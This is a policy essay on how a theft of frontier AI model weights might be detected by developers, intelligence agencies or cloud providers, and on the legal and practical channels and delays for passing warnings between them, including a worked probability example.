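The agency's intercepts may also be ambiguous. If a Chinese official praises the results his team is getting from Claude in an intercepted message, the team may be using an account under a false name, a Chinese model trained on Claude's answers, or a stolen copy. He may also be exaggerating. The agency would have a first sign, but it couldn't recognise a theft of weights without more evidence, such as the file itself or a description of how the team got it. Often the easiest way to check would be to ask the developer to search its logs,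 which may no longer exist.

The NSA is especially poorly placed to detect the start of a theft from a private network inside the United States, because of the legal limits that Gerstell described. A good intelligence source is therefore much more likely to reveal that a state has a model than to catch the state taking it.

The government could also be the first to know if the thief breaks into networks it owns. Anthropic offers versions of Claude for national security work on Amazon's secret and top secret clouds, and said in February 2026 that it did not monitor how people used the models there. Anthropic might still have other ways to notice a theft from these systems, but Amazon and the government agencies would be much closer to the evidence. An agency that found the thief there would have done so by monitoring its own systems, as the State Department did in 2023, and not by spying on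 the thief.

### Perhaps nobody notices for a long time

A theft using only techniques familiar to security specialists could go unnoticed even if everyone had done a fairly good job. The hackers would enter with a real employee's login, copy the weights from a server that routinely reads them, send the weights out slowly and never return. The developer's detailed logs would expire after a few months, and the state behind the theft would keep the model to itself.

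Mandiant reports that discovered espionage intrusions had gone undetected for a median of 122 days. RAND writes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, but it cites an earlier RAND study of how long unknown software flaws stay secret, not how long intrusions last. Still, a thief who leaves after one transfer is likely to be harder to find than one who stays to read email, because there is no continuing activity to detect.

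However, the more a state uses a stolen model, the harder it is to keep the theft completely secret. The state could get some benefit from having a small group of trusted researchers study how the model works, but to get most of the benefit it would have to use the model in its companies, laboratories and hacking units. I would therefore be more surprised if a stolen model in wide use went unnoticed for five years than if one kept in a single secret laboratory went unnoticed for a year.

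### A worked example with invented rates

A simple calculation illustrates who might discover a theft first. Suppose a thief has copied the weights, and each party has a constant chance of discovering this in any month. The rates, which are invented, are 0.05 a month for the developer, 0.03 for the government and 0.02 for the cloud provider. A rate of 0.05 means that, if nobody has discovered the theft yet, the developer has about a 5 percent chance of doing so in the next month.

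Call the rates d, g and p, and call the number of months t. If the three parties' chances are independent of each other and do not change over time, then:

Chance that nobody knows = e^(−(d + g + p) × t)

Chance that the developer is first = d / (d + g + p) × (1 − e^(−(d + g + p) × t))

The second formula also works for the government or the provider, with g or p in place of the d at the start. The rates add up to 0.10 a month, so the chance that nobody knows after 12 months is e^(−1.2), or about 30 percent. The developer has half of the total rate, so its chance of being the first to know is half of the remaining 70 percent, or about 35 percent.

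Now suppose that the developer's logs expire after three months and its rate falls to zero. The total rate is 0.10 for three months and 0.05 for the next nine, and the chance that nobody knows rises to e^(−0.75), or 47 percent. The table gives this result and two variations. (Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

| After 12 months | Developer first | Government first | Provider first | Nobody knows |
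|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rates | 35% | 21% | 14% | 30% |
| Developer's logs expire after three months | 13% | 24% | 16% | 47% |
| Logs expire, but the government's rate is doubled | 12% | 41% | 14% | 33% |
| Half the thieves are careless and half leave no trace | 23% | 14% | 9% | 55% |

When the logs expire, the government becomes the most likely to notice the theft first, although it is no better at detection than before. Its chance of being first rises by only three percentage points. Most of the drop in the developer's chance is added to the chance that nobody knows about the theft. If governments usually noticed thefts first, that could therefore mean developers were bad at detecting them.

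With these numbers, keeping the logs for the full year leaves a 30 percent chance that nobody knows about the theft, slightly better than the 33 percent chance if the government's rate doubles. Storing logs is also much simpler than recruiting twice as many spies in the right places, though old logs help only if they contain a trace of the theft and someone goes back to look.

Neither assumption in the formula is realistic. The developer's chance of detecting the theft is probably highest during the transfer and much lower a week later, while the government's may grow as more people use the stolen model. The parties' chances are also not independent, because a thief who is good at evading one party is probably good at evading the others.

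The last row of the table shows how much this can matter. It covers a hypothetical case in which half of all thefts are by careless thieves, whom each party detects at twice the original rate, and half are by thieves whom nobody can detect. The average rates are the same as in the first row, but the chance that nobody knows of a theft after a year rises from 30 to 55 percent. Nearly all the thefts that were discovered would be careless ones, so anyone who judged the defences by those cases would think they worked very well.

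## Who would warn whom, and what would delay the warning?

Whoever first discovers a theft of model weights will probably need help from someone else. A developer that finds a suspicious transfer may not know who received it, and an intelligence service that hears of a stolen model can't fix the security flaw the thief used. As of early December 2026, the United States has several channels for passing on a warning. Most of them predate concern about model weights, and officials announced the newest only in October.

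### From the developer to the government

A developer can call the FBI, which investigates, or CISA, which helps victims remove intruders and warns other organisations that may be at risk. Either agency can accept whatever the developer is willing to share, from a single internet address to complete copies of its servers.

Few laws require a developer to report an intrusion. Under a 2023 SEC rule, listed companies must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The attorney general can allow a delay if an announcement would endanger national security or public safety, so a company that wants more time has a reason to talk to the FBI early. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but these include the theft of model weights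 only if it causes death or injury. If a foreign state copied a model and kept it for research, the California law would not require the developer to report it.

The White House has been building its own channel. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and more board oversight, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force putting the accord into practice.

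*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches and hacks at the developers. The task force's leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". However, the accord is not legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding", and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

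Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) that that meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. The period ends around 12 February 2027. On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, including an end-of-December deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

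Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations article that the task force and the companies should agree on notification procedures for major AI incidents. Without such procedures, a developer has to decide during a crisis whom to call and how sure it needs to be before calling.

### Why a company might hesitate to call

Logs can contain customers' data, and customers could sue a company for handing them over. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to reduce that risk by giving companies legal protection when they share signs of an attack with the government or each other. These signs can include a description of what the attackers took, so the law fits the theft of weights well. To be protected, companies must follow the law's rules, such as removing personal details unrelated to the threat. Reports to the government are protected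 mainly when they go through the Department of Homeland Security, so a company that phones an FBI agent it knows may not be covered.

The law expired in autumn 2025, at the end of its ten-year term, and Congress has since alternated between short renewals and lapses. A stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill, unlike the Senate version, would renew it for ten years (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will accept a long renewal only if it includes provisions to stop CISA, the agency, from doing things he says threaten free speech. The administration wants a simple extension.

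If the law lapses again, companies can still share information, but their lawyers will want to review each case more carefully, which might delay a warning by a few days. That delay would do little harm if the theft were already over, but it could matter a great deal if the attackers were still copying the weights.

Even with the law in force, a developer has reasons to keep quiet about a break-in. The law limits how regulators can use what a company shares, but it does not stop them from learning of the same break-in elsewhere and opening a case. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the new task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), and his agency can sue companies over poor data security. A developer that uses the new channel would therefore be reporting its break-in to an agency that could sue it. News of a theft could also frighten customers and investors.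 OpenAI told neither the FBI nor the public about its 2023 break-in, and a company that was unsure whether it had lost anything would be even more tempted to stay silent.

Often the developer won't know what it has seen. Suppose two terabytes leave its network one night under an engineer's login. The engineer may have been setting up a new data centre, so the security team will ask him, then his manager, then perhaps the cloud provider. Checking first is sensible, because the FBI would soon stop reading reports from a company that reported every odd transfer. But each question takes time, and a thief using the engineer's login may also be reading his messages. An agreed deadline would help. For example, a developer could promise to report any large transfer from the systems that hold its weights if it couldn't explain the transfer within 24 hours.

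### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The route can work well when a company has something definite to report, as a recent case shows. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't calculate how long the companies took to report them.

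Warning the public went less smoothly. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate acceleration of the move to newer encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Two days earlier, Anthropic had published an attack on a different kind of cryptography, unrelated to the secret findings. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Bitcoin plunged. The companies and the government then coordinated their statements of 5 December to calm the public.

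A suspected theft of model weights would be much harder to report than a cryptographic attack, mainly because the government could not check it as easily. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), on Anthropic's cryptographic work from earlier in the year, explains that if an attack recovers secret keys in a few hours, the discoverer can send the code for anyone to run. Smaller improvements are harder to check, because even when a computer can verify a proof, a human expert may still have to confirm that it proves the right thing. A developer that sees a suspicious transfer has no such code to send, only records that are consistent with both a theft and an engineer moving files.

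Fear of blame can also delay a warning. The companies could say that the weaknesses were in the mathematics and had always existed, and that finding them was an impressive achievement. But a company that reports a theft of weights admits that its own security failed. It may also have to name an employee as a suspect, even though he could be innocent.

Finally, a company can take time to write a careful report about a mathematical weakness because the weakness will still be there next month. Evidence of a theft disappears as logs expire and hackers abandon the servers they rented, and the thief may also notice the investigation and destroy what is left. The December case is therefore good evidence that the leading developers have working contacts in the government and can keep a secret with it, but weak evidence that they would report a theft quickly.

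### From the government to the developer

When an intelligence service learns that someone has stolen from an American company, the FBI usually tells the company. A 2013 executive order required agencies to produce unclassified reports of cyber threats to specific American targets and get them to those targets quickly. Agencies often use a tear line, a passage in a classified report worded so that people without access to the rest can read it. A tear line about a stolen model might give the company's name, an approximate date and a server address. It would leave out how the agency knew, which the company would want to know to judge whether the warning was reliable.

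A 2015 directive also gives the intelligence agencies a formal "duty to warn", but it covers threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap people, not data theft.

CISA can pass on technical signs of an intrusion, help a victim search for them, and publish them for everyone, which is useful if the same hackers may have broken into several developers' networks. A developer that sells to the defence department can get information about foreign hackers from the NSA's cybersecurity collaboration centre. In 2023 the NSA set up the AI Security Center within that centre to give advice on protecting AI systems, including their weights. Both centres can tell a developer what to look for, but they need its permission to search its network.

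The April 2026 memo promised developers more intelligence, but its subject was distillation. The new task force may be more useful here, because its chair, Clayton, also oversees the intelligence agencies. As Director of National Intelligence, he can declassify a report after consulting the agency that produced it. He also now deals regularly with the developers' leaders, so a warning from him would not get lost at a help desk, as the FBI's first call to the Democratic National Committee did.

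The head of a company who receives a warning has to choose whom to tell, because someone else searches the logs. If an employee helped the thief, the head may unknowingly tell that employee. The FBI might prefer to investigate the security team quietly before warning it, which would protect the investigation but delay the search.

Warnings are probably delayed most often to protect sources. If only eight people in a foreign ministry know that their country has a stolen model, and the American developer suddenly changes every password, the ministry will look closely at those eight. An agent among them could be imprisoned or killed. If the source is an intercept, the agency could lose access that took years to get. The thief may also have come in through a software flaw that the NSA uses for its own operations and the software's maker doesn't know about. The government has a formal process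 for deciding whether to tell the maker about such flaws, and until it decides, officials may not be able to tell the developer how the thief got in.

An agency may also delay a warning so that it can keep watching the engineers who work with the stolen model, which could reveal which units use it and for what. The case for delay is stronger for weights than for most stolen goods because a warning cannot bring them back, and an official could reasonably ask what the developer would do with the news.

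A developer warned of a theft could find out whether the thief was still in its network, protect its next model and check whether other secrets had been taken. It could also tell the government what the stolen model can do, which the people assessing the threat would need to know. If the theft were still under way, the developer might be able to stop it. An agency therefore has far less excuse for delaying a warning when it sees hackers preparing to copy the weights, or copying them, than when it learns of a theft from the previous year.

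Lastly, analysts wait for corroboration. One intercepted boast is weak evidence, and an agency will want to be sure before it tells a major company that China has stolen from it. Looking for a second source may take months.

### Through a third party

A cloud provider that sees something odd can tell the developer, because the developer is its customer. Telling the government directly is harder. Federal privacy law restricts what a provider can volunteer about its customers' data, with exceptions such as when the customer agrees. Similar limits slowed the FBI's efforts to identify Storm-0558's victims in 2023. It is therefore natural for the provider to tell the developer, who then tells the government. That works badly if the developer would rather not know, or if the intruder controls the account that receives the provider's warnings.

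The new accord does little to change this. Google is one of its six signatories, but Amazon and Microsoft, which also run frontier models for other companies, did not sign. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, as do Anthropic and OpenAI. Members of this industry group agreed in 2025 to share information about threats to frontier AI. A company can ask other members whether they have seen the same intruder, which may be easier than calling the FBI. But the members compete, and a developer might not want its rivals to be the first to hear that its weights were stolen. A provider also has its own reputation to protect if the thief came in through its systems.

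A security company may find a developer's files while investigating someone else's network, or notice the developer's machines contacting a server it already knows is hostile. It can then warn the developer, the FBI or both. FireEye, for example, called the FBI before it called SolarWinds. If the developer has hired the company, the contract usually requires the company to keep its findings confidential. Victims often hire the company through their lawyers, which helps keep the report out of later lawsuits but also lets a lawyer decide when to tell the FBI.

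The longest route starts with an allied service. Suppose Dutch intelligence found an American model on a computer in a foreign laboratory. It would tell the NSA or the CIA, which would tell the FBI, which would tell the developer. Intelligence services normally require recipients to get permission before passing information on, so the Americans would have to ask the Dutch before warning the company. The Dutch have been cautious about this since American officials talked to reporters about Dutch work against Cozy Bear. Each service may also remove details to protect the source. The developer might end up with only general advice to check for unusual activity, which it should be doing anyway.

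The Dutch could call the developer directly. But the developer might never have heard of the caller, and US officials would probably resent learning of the theft from the developer.

### Former officials on the payroll

Developers have recruited people who know how to deal with the agencies. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after he retired as director of the NSA. In 2025 Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, to a council that advises it on national security.

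Former intelligence officials are useful mainly because they know whom to call. A former NSA director who has a list of suspicious server addresses can reach someone who will take it seriously, probably the same day. He can also interpret a guarded reply. If an official says only that a company "may want to review" its February logs, he would understand that someone has seen suspicious activity, whereas an engineer might leave the review until next week.

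Former officials are not allowed to reveal secrets they learned in office, and friends still in the agencies are not allowed to tell them new ones. Some former officials keep a security clearance, but they still need an official reason to see a particular report. Someone who receives a secret briefing may then be barred from repeating it to the engineers who could act on it. Informal calls also leave no record, so nobody can later establish who knew what or make sure that smaller developers heard the same thing. I expect informal contacts to speed up a warning that both sides want to give, but to make little difference to one that an agency has decided to hold back.

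### Should the government warn on thin evidence?

The main reason to warn a developer early is that its logs may soon be deleted. Suppose an agency thinks there is a one-in-five chance that an intercepted message refers to a real theft, and the developer keeps detailed logs for 90 days. If the agency warns at once, the developer's security team will spend perhaps a week searching, probably without finding anything. If the agency waits three months for a second source, the relevant logs may be gone. A wasted week would do much less harm than losing track of one of the most valuable files in the world.

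CISA already gives early warnings about ransomware. When it gets a tip that criminals have entered a network and may be about to lock its files, it tells the victim straight away. It sent more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023. Some of the victims might have escaped anyway, but a mistaken warning does little harm, and a warning can't prevent the attack once the files are locked.

The argument against warning on every hint is that intelligence about theft from a developer, unlike intelligence about ransomware at a hospital, may come from a source the agency could never replace. If one warning in ten exposed its source, this policy would soon leave the government unable to notice the next theft. Vague warnings also make recipients less willing to act. The DNC's IT staff searched several times on the FBI's word and found nothing, and a developer in that position might stop looking after the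 third call. A wrong theory can do harm too. In 2023 the British spent two days collecting phones because Microsoft had guessed wrong.

A government can ask for logs without mentioning a theft or giving any other reason. US law lets the government require a cloud provider to preserve a customer's records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while it seeks a court order. An official could also ask a developer to voluntarily save the logs it keeps itself. If the government asked all the leading developers at the same time, the request would reveal very little about the source.

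If developers kept detailed logs for a year, the government would have much less reason to rush its warnings. It could then reserve warnings based on thin evidence for cases where the thief may still be inside the network. It should accept more false alarms in those cases, because the developer can still prevent the weights from being stolen.

### What each side needs from the other

To confirm a theft, the developer needs something to search for. A date would help, because a large developer's network produces too many records for anyone to read closely. A server address would help more. If the agency doesn't want to reveal which address it knows, it can hide the real one in a list of several hundred and ask the developer to report the results for all of them.

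The government needs to know what the developer finds, including when it finds nothing. Suppose an agency reads in a message that the last part of a model arrived on 14 March. The developer searches its records from the preceding weeks and discovers that one of its servers sent 40 gigabytes a night to a rented machine in Ohio. It gives the machine's address to the FBI, which gets a court order and learns that the machine forwarded everything to an address abroad. The agency then checks whether the hackers it is watching ever used that foreign address. Although none of these records would be convincing alone, together they would be hard to explain except as theft of the model.

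If the search finds nothing, neither side can be sure what happened, because the logs may be incomplete or the message may have been about a distilled model.

An agency with access to the thief's computer could examine the file to determine whether it contains the stolen weights. The developer can supply a digital fingerprint of its weights, a short code calculated from the whole file. Identical files give the same code, so the agency can check for a match without holding the developer's copy. But the codes won't match if the thief has converted the file to another format or compressed it. The agency would then do better to compare a few thousand of the individual weights, allowing for rounding. These would not match between models that different companies had trained separately, even if one model had learned from the other's answers.

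A match would also show which version of the model the thief had. The developer could then work out when that version was created and which of its servers had held it, and begin its search with those servers from that date.
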